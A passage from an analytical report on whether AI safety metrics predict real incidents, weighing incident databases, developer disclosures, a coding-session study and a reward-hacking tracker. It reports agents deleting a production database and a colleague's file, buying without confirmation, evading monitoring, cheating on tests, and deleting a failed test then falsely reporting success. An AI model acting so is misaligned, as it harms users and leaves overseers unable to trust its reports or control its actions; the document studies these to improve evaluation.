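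Each of these tricks can be detected in another measure, such as accuracy or AUROC, which is another reason to publish the measures separately. Private questions and attackers who adapt to each defence make scores harder to inflate, but also harder for outsiders to reproduce.

### Evidence from real incidents

The most direct test of an indicator would be whether models with worse scores later cause more harm. Rabanser and colleagues attempt part of this by matching three known failures with their metrics:

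| Incident | Metrics that they say could have given warning |
|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to | Severity of errors, robustness to rewording |
| OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation | Compliance with rules, consistency of actions |
| A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice | Calibration, consistency of answers |

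The paper concludes that systematic testing could have identified each weakness before release. But it chose its metrics after the failures were known, and it did not measure these systems before the incidents. With 12 metrics available, almost any failure will match at least one. A stronger test would set the metrics and thresholds in advance and count false alarms.

False alarms matter because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 models will cause a serious incident, and an indicator flags 90% of such models and 10% of the others. It will flag about 12 models, of which only about 2 will cause an incident. That may be accurate enough for deciding which models to inspect more closely, but not for deciding which to ban.

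Incident databases cannot yet provide the missing evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model classified the reports by type and severity, rating about 79% as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe.

These reports are unverified, and the collection does not record how much people used each model. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reports per use falls by a third. Overeagerness is the most common specific category, at 43.4% of reports, compared with 6.0% for reward hacking. Measures of calibration, reasoning and robustness do not directly test whether an agent goes beyond what its user wanted, so they could miss much of what users complain about.

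Cases published by developers have a similar limitation. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Some of the details are valuable, but the number of cases depends on how hard the company looks for them and how much it discloses, so a developer that publishes nothing would appear safer than one that reports every case.

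Safety tests can produce real incidents. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Observing an agent's actions in such a test can reveal a danger before wider use, but this is a different kind of evidence from a calibration or consistency score.

Records of ordinary use are more informative because researchers can also count the sessions without incidents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe attempts to evade monitoring and severe misrepresentations of success each appeared in around 2% of sessions. In one example, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

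With 8,600 sessions, the standard error on a 2% rate is about 0.15 percentage points, although sessions from the same user or project may be related, which would make the error larger. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so they do not represent all coding agents. Researchers could still use rates like these to properly test an indicator if they first recorded several models' scores on it and then compared the rates across those models.

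### The Gray Swan tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Its reward hacking test gives agents 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeats each variant five times and reports the average share of runs in which an agent cheated. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument for this kind of test, which is that cheating on ordinary tasks may be a warning about higher-stakes situations. Anthropic research from August 2026 offers some support. Faisal reports that models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misbehaviour. This result connects training with behaviour in experiments, but it does not establish that the tracker's scores predict incidents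 in use.

The tracker can at least be compared with a measure of reliability. The table ranks seven models tested on both Gray Swan's test and Humanity's First Exam, where 1 is the best result.

| Model | Exam families solved on all 16 attempts | Exam rank | Runs with cheating | Cheating rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 1 | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 2 | 1.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 3 | 8.0% | 5 |
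| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4 | 4.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 5 | 18.6% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 6 | 4.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 7 | 62.8% | 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.79, but seven models are too few to establish a relation. With seven independent models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0 and 0.97. The agreement also depends on the two best models and the worst one. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.21. *BenchBench* (2026) similarly found a rank correlation of 0.46 between two measures of faulty test questions, but with only six question-writing systems, the 95% interval ran from −0.57 to 1.00.

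The seven models come from only three companies, so they are not independent. OpenAI's two models lead both lists, but something about OpenAI's training could affect the two results separately. The individual cheating rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate may differ from that of Claude Fable 5.2, even though their measured rates are tied.

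The models rank differently on the tracker's other benchmarks. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach an agent through material it reads. A company that chose an agent by its cheating score alone could therefore pick one that is easier for outsiders to hijack.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its independence makes the scores more credible as measurements, but they measure only behaviour in tests. The Hugging Face attack cannot validate them because it happened four months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

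A study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a test score and the rate of real incidents. For each model, researchers would need a score from before release and an incident rate from comparable use. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so 29 releases from three companies would provide less evidence than 29 independent models.
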